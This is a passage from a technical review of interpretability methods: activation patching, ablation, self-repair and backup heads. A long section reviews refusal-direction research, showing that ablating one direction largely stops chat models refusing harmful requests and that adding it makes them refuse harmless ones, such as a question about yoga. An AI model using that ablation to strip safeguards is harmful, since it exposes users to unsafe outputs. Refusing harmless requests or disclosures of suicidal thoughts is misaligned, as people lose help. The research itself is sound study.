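*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) generalises this comparison. If later layers respond approximately linearly, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the learned direction removed 46.7 per cent of the logit difference, while patching the whole activation increased it by 8 per cent. If the effects add, patching the rest would increase it by about 55 per cent.

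Patching the validated direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, by 17 points. An excess is therefore not enough to reject a direction, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of it to the training objective. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so minimising it favours directions that overshoot. In the three-unit network, for example, the direction that maximises the output for a patch from 5 into 1 is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), halfway between the readout and the difference between the activations. Patching along it gives an output of 9.3, while copying the whole activation gives 5.

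Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in language models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained DAS with cross-entropy on film reviews, at the last state before the output. Patching the learned direction changed the relative scores of "terrible" and "great" three times as much as replacing the whole input. Changing only the objective, to a squared error that targeted the effect of replacing the input, brought the effect of DAS close to that target across fourteen models. DAS with cross-entropy also produced effects, mostly by changing attention, at sites deeper inside the network where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

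Patching the whole activation is a fair reference only if it should produce the predicted answer. For some pairs in the AND network it shouldn't, so the hypothesis predicts that patching only the subspace will do better than patching the whole activation.

### Activations that no input produces

Patching the composite direction in the three-unit network gives the activation (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often interventions create such unnatural activations and when this matters. They proved that swapping coordinates between natural activations always gives another natural activation only if every combination of coordinate values occurs naturally. For example, if the natural activations fill a circle of radius r, a swap can land r√2 from its centre.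 In language models, they found unnatural activations after adding a difference in means, after replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and after patching with Boundless DAS.

Many of these departures are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. Patching the third unit from 5 into 1 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, but this differs from the natural activation for 5, (5, 0, 5), only in the disconnected first unit. It is 2.8 from the nearest natural activation, farther than the composite patch at 2.4, so the size of a departure doesn't identify the misleading patch.

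The difference between the composite patch and (5, 0, 5) also has no effect on the output, since both activations give 5. The patch is harmless if the claim concerns the output, but misleading if the claim is that the first two units normally carry x. Grant and colleagues therefore judge whether a departure is harmful by the claim the experiment is meant to support.

Nonlinear units can cause more serious problems. Grant and colleagues describe a network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. The natural activations feeding these units are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then assigns the input to class A, but only because the third hidden unit becomes active, which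 is inactive for all four natural activations. In an extended version of the network, the same edit leads to class A in some contexts and to a third class in others, so a researcher who tested only the first kind of context would miss the second result.

Their remedy, the counterfactual latent loss, adds a penalty to the DAS loss. For each patch, the researchers collect natural activations that have the variable values the patched activation x′ should have, and average them to obtain a target t. The penalty is

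L = ½‖x′ − t‖² − ½cos(x′, t)

and it is lowest when x′ equals t. In the three-unit network, it favours (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction along which activations actually vary. Patching along this direction from 5 into 1 gives exactly (5, 0, 5). In GPT-2's MLP, a patch that reproduced the natural activation for the opposite name order would have the same effect as copying the whole activation, so the 46.7 per cent would disappear.

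Grant and colleagues tested the penalty on the price task that the Boundless DAS study had used with Alpaca. With a small weight, the penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, they replaced the usual DAS loss with the penalty, applied only to the subspaces under test. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another, fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and interchange accuracy stayed above 99 per cent.

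The subspaces trained with the penalty also worked better on a separate group of classes. Across 30 training runs, those with a larger distance tended to have lower accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73). However, the runs used different losses, so the distance itself may not explain the difference in accuracy.

The method needs natural examples of every combination of values that a patch might create. The price dataset contained few, so the researchers generated a matching example for each patch. An average of natural activations may also behave unnaturally. In the network with classes A and B, the mean of the two class-A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the hidden units, so it doesn't count as class A. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee a patch avoids hidden pathways, and they showed better transfer only on synthetic data.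 *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an alternative that moves activations along a curved surface fitted to natural activations instead of along a straight line.

Researchers can also check for unnatural activations after the search. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for patches that change how confident Gemma 3 claims to be in its answers. Patching at one token position recovered 24.3 per cent of the original confidence, while patching at the next position recovered none, although both patches moved the activations about equally far from their original values. General disruption therefore probably does not explain the recovery. The successful patch could still work through a dormant pathway, because a small movement in a sensitive direction may be enough to activate one, and the next position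 may not have such a pathway.

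## Redundant and jointly required carriers

Patching and ablation can give different results even when the patch works entirely through pathways the model normally uses, because a behaviour may have several carriers, meaning directions or components that hold information it depends on. If each carrier is sufficient on its own, patching one produces the behaviour, but ablating one may not stop it. If the behaviour needs all its carriers, ablating one stops it, but patching one may not produce it.

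### Either carrier or both

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the behaviour appears if either exceeds 0.4. Inputs that produce the behaviour have the activation (1, 0) or (0, 1), and neutral inputs have (0, 0). A model with two refusal directions, each for a different kind of request, would work like this. Adding (1, 0) to a neutral activation produces the behaviour, and so does patching in the first coordinate from a (1, 0) input.

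Ablating a single direction cannot remove the behaviour from both kinds of input. Zero ablation of a unit direction (a, b) turns (1, 0) into (b², −ab) and (0, 1) into (−ab, a²). To stop the behaviour on both, a² and b² would each have to be at most 0.4, which is impossible because they sum to 1. Using any average of the three activations as the reference value, instead of zero, also fails. The smallest necessary subspace is therefore the whole plane, although one direction is sufficient.

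The diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), could score perfectly in a patching search even though ablating it never stops the behaviour. Patching along it from either kind of input into a neutral one gives (0.5, 0.5), which produces the behaviour. Ablating it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5), both of which still produce the behaviour.

Suppose the behaviour appears only if both coordinates of a two-dimensional activation exceed 0.4, and inputs with the behaviour have the activation (1, 1). Ablating the first coordinate gives (0, 1) and stops the behaviour. Patching the first coordinate into a neutral input gives (1, 0), which doesn't produce the behaviour. Patching along the diagonal copies both coordinates and does produce it.

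Ablation also affects the "either" rule differently if every input with the behaviour has the activation (1, 1). The coordinates are then duplicates, as in Jiang's network that writes one variable twice, and ablating the diagonal removes both.

| Rule | Activations with the behaviour | Ablating the first coordinate | Ablating the diagonal | Patching the first coordinate | Patching the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
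| Either | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Stops it on (1, 0) only | Doesn't stop it | Produces it from (1, 0) only | Produces it |
| Either | (1, 1) | Doesn't stop it | Stops it | Produces it | Produces it |
| Both | (1, 1) | Stops it | Stops it | Doesn't produce it | Produces it |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for whole components. Denoising one component at a time finds both inputs of an OR gate but neither input of an AND gate, and noising does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to circuits with many gates. The smallest set of connections that reproduces the behaviour includes every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest set that satisfies completeness, which concerns what the model can still do without the circuit, includes every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate. The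 two sets may therefore share only one connection at each of these gates, even in a fully understood circuit.

### Carriers in different layers or positions

A search can find the diagonal only if both coordinates belong to the same activation vector. DAS rotates the vector at one layer and token position, so if the two carriers sit at different tokens, no direction in either vector contains both. Under the "both" rule, every patch at a single site then fails, whatever the rotation. If the carriers are instead duplicate copies, every ablation at a single site fails.

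For positions in the same layer, a researcher can concatenate the vectors and search for a direction in the resulting space. This doesn't work across layers, because patching along a direction requires the base run's current component along it, and the later layer's share of that component depends on how the patch has already changed the earlier layer. The researcher can instead patch a separate subspace at each layer during the same run.

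If layers 5 and 9 each write a carrier at the same token position, the residual stream at that position contains both after layer 9, unless something has cancelled one. But the layers in between may already have used the first carrier or copied it to other positions, and a patch after layer 9 can't undo that.

### Many sufficient carriers, none of them necessary

Khemais shows that this disagreement doesn't require a logic gate. In the theory of level and contrast described earlier, carrier i has the coefficient αᵢ(x) on input x, and βᵢ is the linear readout's response to that carrier.

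A positive score means answer A and a negative score means answer B. The donor x_A has a positive score, and the receiver x_B has a negative score g_B. The dissociation theorem gives the exact conditions for changing the receiver's answer to A:

- Patching carrier i from the donor succeeds if βᵢ[αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)] > −g_B.
- Ablating carrier i succeeds if −βᵢαᵢ(x_B) > −g_B.

The first condition depends on the carrier's contrast and the second on its level in the receiver, and neither bounds the other.

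Khemais constructs a case with n identical carriers, for any n ≥ 2. Each carrier has β = 1 and a coefficient of 1 in the donor and −½ in the receiver. The receiver's score is −1. Patching any one carrier adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Ablating any one carrier adds only 0.5, which raises the score to −0.5 and doesn't change the answer.

The carriers also fail the usual necessity test on the donor. With three carriers, the donor scores 3.5, and ablating one carrier lowers the score only to 2.5. Each carrier is sufficient but not necessary, even though no component has adjusted to the ablation.

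The reason is another identity in the theory. Deleting a set of carriers leaves a gap between the donor's and receiver's scores equal to the contrast in everything outside that set. With three carriers the gap is 4.5, and deleting one leaves 3. An ablation has to remove the whole gap to make the network treat the two inputs alike, whereas a patch only has to supply enough of it to cross the decision threshold.

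Khemais also links this kind of redundancy to patches that overshoot the donor's score. The construction doesn't show this link, since one patch closes only 1/n of the gap.

To test the theory, Khemais trained small transformers to look up the value for a key. A marker indicates whether the prompt shows the key itself or a scrambled version that the network has to decode first. In one network, patching the output of the first-layer MLP changed the answer on 85 per cent of pairs, but the network still answered 57 per cent of scrambled prompts correctly after the weights that feed this output were ablated. The carrier was therefore partly necessary, though less so than the patching result suggests.

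In another network, ablating one attention head made the model decode unscrambled keys on 93 per cent of plain prompts, while it still answered 96 per cent of scrambled prompts correctly. When the MLP in the same layer was ablated too, the model made the opposite error, taking scrambled keys at face value 98 per cent of the time and answering plain prompts almost perfectly. A researcher who removes carriers one at a time therefore can't assume that each removal will strengthen the effect of the one before.

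### Backup components and self-repair

In a real model, deleting a component can also change what later components do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. When they ablated all three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over the copying. They suggested that the model was robust to such losses because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

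In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score when the replaced layer was near the middle of the network.

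They describe two mechanisms that would look the same in such an experiment. Suppose the output is x + f, where x normally equals some input value u.

- In erasure, f = −x, so the output is always 0.
- In self-repair, f is 0 while x equals u and becomes u when x changes, so the output is always u.

In both cases, setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged, but only self-repair involves a component that starts working after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues found signs of both. After the ablation, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score lowered it less.

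Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the evidence to single attention heads and ordinary training text. They compared the drop in the correct token's score after ablating a head with the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that score. Self-repair is the difference between the two, so if the direct effect is 0.5 and ablation lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly between prompts, and ablation sometimes improved the prediction.

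Part of the compensation came from normalisation, which divides the final activation by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the activation smaller, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron adds −0.7x in response, ablating the head removes both contributions. The score then falls by only 0.3x, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

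*Copy Suppression* (2023) had already described both kinds of response in GPT-2 small. When the name movers are ablated, heads that suppress the predicted name attend to it less, so they suppress it less. Backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

### Varying the strength of an ablation

A single ablation can't show whether a component switched on or was already responding in proportion to the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers set these core neurons to

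a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the present one. The dose λ is 1 in the intact model and 0 at the midpoint. At −1, the neuron takes its value from the other statement, as in an ordinary patch. Ablation at the midpoint and patching are thus two points on the same scale.

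At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later direction r contributed to the right answer. They gave r the value it had on the other statement, with the core at the mirrored dose, and recorded how far the right answer's lead fell. Their proposed law is

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_rλ

Here own_r is r's contribution at the midpoint, and the slope γ_r measures how strongly that contribution depends on the core's signal. The direction r is a counterweight if γ_r is negative and a relay if it is positive. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at doses of ±½, depending on the model.

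One neuron in Gemma-2 9B illustrates Ahmad and colleagues' explanation of self-repair. On true statements, the neuron's own contribution is −0.33 and the core's signal adds −0.73 (γ), for a total of −1.06 in the intact model. Setting the core to its midpoint removes γ and leaves −0.33. This increase of 0.73 looks like repair, but the neuron still opposes the right answer, only less strongly. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair in general is the release of a connection that was already active.

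The measurements are evidence against a component that switches on suddenly, but they don't establish that the response is exactly linear. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, and a quadratic curve predicted them better than a straight line did. The share of counterweights may not generalise, because the researchers tested only one task and selected directions by whether they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

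More seriously, a negative slope doesn't show that a component opposed the answer before the ablation. The invented contributions below include a backup that the core normally suppresses completely and that becomes active gradually as the core is ablated.

| Component | λ = 1 | λ = ½ | λ = 0 | λ = −½ | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the answer when intact | −0.70 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
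| Backup released gradually | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| Backup that switches on suddenly | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The component that opposes the answer and the gradually released backup both have a slope of −0.7, so both count as counterweights, even though the backup takes over when the core's signal disappears. In each of the four models, the neuron that Ahmad and colleagues feature opposes the answer when the model is intact, so their explanation fits those cases well.

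The law is less convincing for the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed it, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppressing head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the five backup heads among the seven had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that these backups do more than stop opposing the answer. It measures how much the effect of ablating each head grew once the three name movers were removed. Ranking heads by this growth placed a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score computed from the intact model. If a component merely opposed the core, the effect of ablating it would shrink instead, as in the table, where the change in output falls from 0.70 in the intact model to zero at the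 midpoint.

Gong and colleagues also found that ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as expected if the two groups are redundant. The comparison with Ahmad and colleagues' results isn't exact, because the two studies used different ablations and Ahmad and colleagues varied only two of the three name movers. But the results are compatible if the name movers normally suppress the backups through fixed connections.

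### Consequences for a removal search

Backups make a removal search miss carriers in two ways. Ablating the main carrier does little damage, so the search underestimates its importance, and a dormant backup produces no signal for the search to detect. Gong and colleagues proved that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. When they do, gradient descent on the loss from the intact model won't distinguish them.

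A researcher can instead repeat the search on the ablated model and add whatever has become important. In Ahmad and colleagues' notation, r is worth adding if own_r is positive, because r then still supports the answer with the core at its midpoint. If own_r is zero or negative, as for the Gemma neuron, ablating r won't help to stop the behaviour.

The reference value matters here too, because it determines the dose. Zero ablation gives a dose of λ = 2m/Δ, which is zero only if the midpoint is zero. Mean ablation over a balanced dataset gives a dose that averages close to zero but can be far from it for individual pairs. For one of GPT-2's name movers, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40 per cent of pairs. Resampling from a balanced set of inputs tends to give a dose near 1 or −1, so it either changes almost nothing or reverses the signal. A search that uses these methods therefore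 compares candidate directions at different doses.

Some behaviours have no backup that such a search would find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things in four models and running the same discovery method on what remained. The new circuits reproduced almost none of the behaviour, though the method could have missed a more widely distributed backup.

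Researchers can also prevent compensation by holding later components at their original values. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the measured loss then rises from 0.3x to x. This measures the head's normal contribution, but testing whether the model can work without the head requires letting later layers recompute.

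## The refusal direction: one direction tested by removal and by addition

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues traced this behaviour to a single direction in each model they studied. When they ablated the direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. The direction therefore seems to be both necessary and sufficient for refusal. A direction can easily have one of these properties without the other, and this one seems to have both partly because the researchers chose it for passing both tests. They also tested sufficiency by adding the direction, which is a different intervention from patching.

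### Finding and testing the direction

The study covered 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction. The chat format inserts these tokens before every answer, so they are the same for all prompts, but by then the model has read the whole request. At each layer and each of these positions, the researchers computed the difference in means:

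r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

A model with 32 layers and five such positions yields 160 candidates. The researchers tested each one on 32 further instructions of each kind, measuring how well ablating it stopped refusal, how well adding it induced refusal, and how little else changed. They kept the best candidate.

The final test used new prompts. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and ablating the chosen direction largely stopped the refusals. The models normally answered 100 harmless instructions, but adding r made them refuse. With r added, Gemma 7B said that information about the physical benefits of yoga could be dangerous.

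A response counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Gibberish would not count as a refusal under this test, so the researchers also used a classifier to judge whether responses were unsafe, which gibberish usually isn't. In the largest model of each of the five families, removing the direction changed accuracy on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of these questions come close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

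### What the selection explains

Arditi and colleagues chose the refusal direction from a list of candidates rather than optimising a subspace. Two of their three selection criteria were the effects they later reported, which are that ablating the direction stops refusal and adding it induces refusal. If 10 of 160 candidates had the first effect and 20 had the second, we would expect 1.25 candidates to have both even if the effects were unrelated. Testing on new prompts shows that the chosen direction's effects are real, but it doesn't show that a search for one effect would have found the other.

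A better test of agreement would select the best candidate for ablation and the best for addition separately. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) came close to this when they set up the experiments for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. In Llama-3 8B, they chose layer 12 for ablation and layer 16 for addition, at different token positions. In Qwen 7B, they used layer 14 for both.

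Using class means rules out one kind of false positive. In the patching illusion described earlier, a misleading direction includes a dormant part, which has the same value on every normal input. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels any constant, so r has no dormant part at the layer and position where the researchers measured it. It may still include other differences between the two sets of instructions, such as topic or style. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as closer to an existence proof than a study of the best way to extract the direction. They add that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal, which would fit the answer about yoga.

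### How addition differs from patching

Adding r to the mean harmless activation gives the mean harmful activation, so on average addition does the same as patching in the harmful mean, but the two differ on individual prompts. In an invented example, the model refuses whenever the component along the direction exceeds 5, and r has length 6.

| Component along the direction | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
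|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 to 3 | 7 to 9 |
| After patching from the other class | 7 to 9 | 1 to 3 |
| After adding r | 7 to 9 | 13 to 15 |
| After zero ablation | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows give the same range for harmless prompts, but for different reasons. The value depends only on the source after a patch and only on the base after addition, so addition takes a prompt from 1 to 7 regardless of which harmful prompt the researcher has in mind. Addition therefore can't test whether differences among harmful prompts matter. When applied to harmful prompts, it produces values that no normal prompt has.

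Zero ablation works here only because zero is below the threshold. If every value in the first row and the threshold were 10 lower, harmful prompts would lie between −3 and −1 and the threshold would be −5. Zero ablation would then make the model refuse everything, although adding r would still work. The affine correction of Marshall and colleagues does not depend on where zero lies.

The two interventions also differ in scope. Arditi and colleagues added r at one layer but ablated it at two points in every layer, so in an 80-layer model addition edits each token's activation once and ablation edits it 160 times. They measured r at one token position but added it at all of them, including those inside the instruction, where the difference between the class means may not be the same.

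Ablating r at every layer removes every copy of the signal along r, including any that a backup component writes later. A backup that used a different direction would survive. Refusal mostly stopped, so the models apparently had no such backup strong enough to restore it.

### Why one successful direction is not the only one

Suppose a model refuses when a linear score w·h is positive, where h is the activation. If φ is the angle between w and h, the formula derived earlier gives the reduction from ablating a direction at angle θ from w, towards h:

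½|h||w| [cos φ + cos(2θ − φ)]

The original score is |h||w| cos φ, so the reduction is at least as large as the score whenever θ lies between 0 and φ. Ablating any direction between w and h therefore brings the score to zero or below. If w and h are 80 degrees apart, the successful directions span 80 degrees, and the test doesn't distinguish a direction that stops refusal from the others in that range.

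Even more directions can induce refusal. Adding a vector of length s along a unit direction v raises the score by s(w·v). This increase doesn't depend on the activation, unlike the effects of ablation and patching, so any direction with a positive component along w will work if s is large enough. In the earlier three-unit network, adding 1 to the dormant unit raises the output by 2, although ablating or patching that unit doesn't change the output. Arditi and colleagues used the natural length of r, which limits this problem, but many later studies tune the strength.

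Joad and colleagues found that adding a refusal direction induced refusal much more effectively than ablating it removed refusal. They computed 11 directions, each for a different kind of prompt that a model should decline, such as hate speech, help with crimes, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. They computed each direction from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 that the model should answer. In Gemma-2 9B, adding any of the 11 made the model refuse roughly 90 per cent or more of the test prompts, whether or not it should have answered them. Ablating any one direction removed at most 14 per cent of the model's refusals, and for most directions less than 2 per cent.

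*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for addition. One direction came from refusals due to missing knowledge and another from refusals on safety grounds. Adding either direction generally increased refusal, with the strongest effect in Llama models and the weakest in Gemma models.

A linear readout can account for the gap. Let the readout vector w and the activation h be the same unit vector, so the score w · h is 1, and let v be a unit direction whose dot product with w is 0.2. Ablating v lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Adding a vector of length 1 along v raises the score by 0.2, and a vector of length 5 raises it by 1. A researcher can compensate for a poorly aligned direction by adding a longer vector, but ablation can remove only the component the activation already has along that direction.

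In the detailed results for Gemma, four of the 11 directions came from requests that were vague or impossible to fulfil, and ablating any one of them removed less than 5 per cent of the refusals of such requests. These results don't support the conclusion that each direction controls only its own kind of refusal.

Directions computed from a mixture of prompts did much better. When Joad and colleagues drew short questions with clear refusals from all 11 sets, the resulting direction removed an average of 79 per cent of Gemma's refusals across five samples. It removed 96 per cent of refusals based on content, but only 35 per cent of refusals of vague or impossible requests. They conclude that the kinds of refusal share a large component but are not identical.

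The choice of prompts complicates this conclusion. In Gemma, two samples from the same safety dataset gave directions whose ablation removed 2 per cent and 76 per cent of refusals. In Qwen 7B, five random draws under a single mixing rule gave directions whose ablation removed between 17 and 64 per cent. Three of that model's 11 single-kind directions each removed about half of refusals or more when ablated. With only 32 prompts per class, a failed ablation may reflect a poor estimate of the direction, so it is weak evidence that refusal has many separate mechanisms.

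### Refusing on instruction

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions are needed to control refusal by both addition and ablation. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if both methods become more effective up to t dimensions and then level off. A response counts as a success only if it shows the intended behaviour and is coherent, so gibberish after ablation counts as a failure.

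The experiments used Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, with subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions. Each subspace came from 200 differences between paired activations, summarised in three ways: by cluster averages, by principal components, and by a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions without first subtracting the mean. With one cluster, the cluster average is the ordinary difference in means.

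A single direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Adding one induced refusal almost as well as adding five, and ablating one stopped refusal of harmful requests. All three methods produced a working direction in Qwen, and two of them did in Llama. Wang and colleagues conclude that several distinct directions can control the same behaviour.

If the average difference is large compared with the variation around it, the first direction from an uncentred singular value decomposition lies close to the difference in means. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean before looking for directions, so its directions need not be close to that difference. Qwen therefore provides the better evidence for a different direction, because principal components also worked there. In Llama, the method based on principal components was the one that failed.

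To produce the second kind of refusal, which was unrelated to harm, the researchers told the models to refuse every request and then asked ordinary questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. They built new subspaces for these refusals by pairing a refusal with a helpful answer to the same question. Even five-dimensional subspaces failed to control the behaviour. In Llama, addition largely stopped improving after three dimensions with the clustering method, but ablation remained ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed how often the model refused but also made its responses incoherent. Ablating the subspace found for safety refusals also did little to stop refusals on instruction.

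Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that general refusal has a richer geometry. But they extracted the two kinds of subspace differently. For safety refusals, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before the model had answered. For general refusals, they compared activations at the end of complete responses. Those activations may encode that the model has just refused, which needn't involve the same direction as deciding to refuse. The failure is evidence against subspaces built this way, but a search trained on the effects of its interventions, as in later work on refusal, might still find a small subspace.

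### Removing one kind of refusal and leaving another

If two kinds of refusal depend on different parts of the activation, a researcher should be able to remove either one without removing the other. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested this in Gemma-2 9B with harmful requests and with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. The intact model refused every prompt of both kinds.

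They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 by how much more active they were on one kind of prompt than on neutral questions, then set the top 250 to zero. The table gives the percentage of prompts the model refused, as measured by matching phrases.

| Features removed | Harmful requests | Questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Features for harmful requests | 55 | 100 |
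| Features for questions about the model | 95 | 35 |

Removing random features had no effect, and the model answered all neutral questions throughout. A single shared component can't easily produce this pattern, because removing it would reduce both kinds of refusal.

The case is stronger for harmful requests than for questions about the model. A language model judged the same responses. With the first set of features removed, it classed 70 per cent of the responses to harmful requests as formal refusals, 5 per cent as deflections and 25 per cent as neither. Removing the second set reduced formal refusals of questions about the model from 65 to 40 per cent, but deflections rose from 35 to 50 per cent. Most of the lost refusals had become deflections, so the fall from 100 to 35 per cent in the table largely reflects a change of wording. These figures come from about 20 prompts of each kind.

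Khindkar and Povarova also tested sufficiency in a way that resembles patching. On 50 harmless questions, they overwrote each group of features with its average value on prompts the model refuses, instead of shifting the existing values. This made the model refuse 16 per cent of the questions with the first group and 14 per cent with the second. Random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. The features for harmful requests are thus partly necessary for refusal, but clearly sufficient in only a few cases.

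Addition also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. When the researchers added the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests to questions about the model, it still refused, but the rate of words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same length left the rate between 1.1 and 2.2. Joad and colleagues likewise found that their 11 directions differed mainly in how the model refused. Some led it to mention the law or harm, and others led it to say that it was not human or that the request was unclear.

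The two difference directions for such a comparison don't have to be perpendicular. Khindkar and Povarova's classifier directions for the two kinds of prompt are about 75 degrees apart. They note that the angle between two directions doesn't by itself show that the directions act independently when a researcher intervenes on them.

### Restoring a shift that the model makes by itself

Researchers can avoid choosing how strongly to add a direction by measuring a change that occurs naturally and then reversing it. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Risk and Refusal* for messages in which people disclose suicidal thoughts. Models sometimes refuse to engage with these messages, even though the person is seeking support and has not asked for anything harmful.

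The researchers computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. Ablating it reduced refusal of held-out harmful requests from 95 to 12 per cent in Phi-4-mini and from 87 to 2 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B. Ablating a random direction left the rates at 94 and 89 per cent.

They then gave the models written guidance from clinicians on how to respond to a disclosure. The guidance made refusal rare and lowered the average component along the refusal direction by an amount g. If that drop explains the change in behaviour, subtracting g without the guidance should reduce refusal, and adding g back with the guidance should restore it. The table gives the percentage of Reddit posts that each model refused or avoided engaging with. The sample deliberately included many posts that the model had refused before.

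| Condition | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.3 | 34.0 |
| No guidance, direction ablated | 18.6 | 0.3 |
| No guidance, g subtracted | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| Guidance | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Guidance, g added back | 10.5 | 0.5 |

In Phi-4-mini, the shift worked both ways, and random shifts of the same size did not reproduce the effect. In Llama, ablation almost eliminated refusal, but adding g back restored none of it, and random shifts reduced refusal about as much as subtracting g did. So the direction is necessary for these refusals in Llama, but restoring its usual value is not sufficient when the guidance is present, just as patching p in the AND network did not change the answer while q was 0. The guidance must change something besides this direction.

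Ablation in Phi-4-mini also affected two forms of refusal differently on the same posts. Explicit refusals fell from 19.7 to 0.5 per cent, but the wider category in the table fell only to 18.6 per cent. Nearly all the remaining responses were deferral or generic non-engagement, such as referring the person elsewhere without responding to what they had written. Counting only explicit refusals would have made the direction seem necessary for almost all refusals.

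Ablating the direction also affected more than refusal. The share of responses that named the risk of suicide or self-harm fell from 49.8 to 38.4 per cent in Phi-4-mini and from 73.7 to 52.6 per cent in Llama. The share with at least one safety problem, as judged by a language model, rose from 44.7 to 71.4 per cent in Phi-4-mini and from 48.2 to 71.9 per cent in Llama. This supports the suggestion that the direction carries information about harm as well as the decision to refuse.

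### Reasoning models

The models discussed so far begin their answer immediately after the prompt. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which can be many sentences long. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) tested whether ablating one direction still stops refusal in four such models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

They first checked whether the chain of thought influences the decision. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains and then five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied less when they followed the same chain, so the decision was not always fixed before the reasoning began. On prompts with mixed outcomes, the outcome was often settled in the first sentence for a distilled version of Llama, but became clear more gradually for GPT-OSS 20B.

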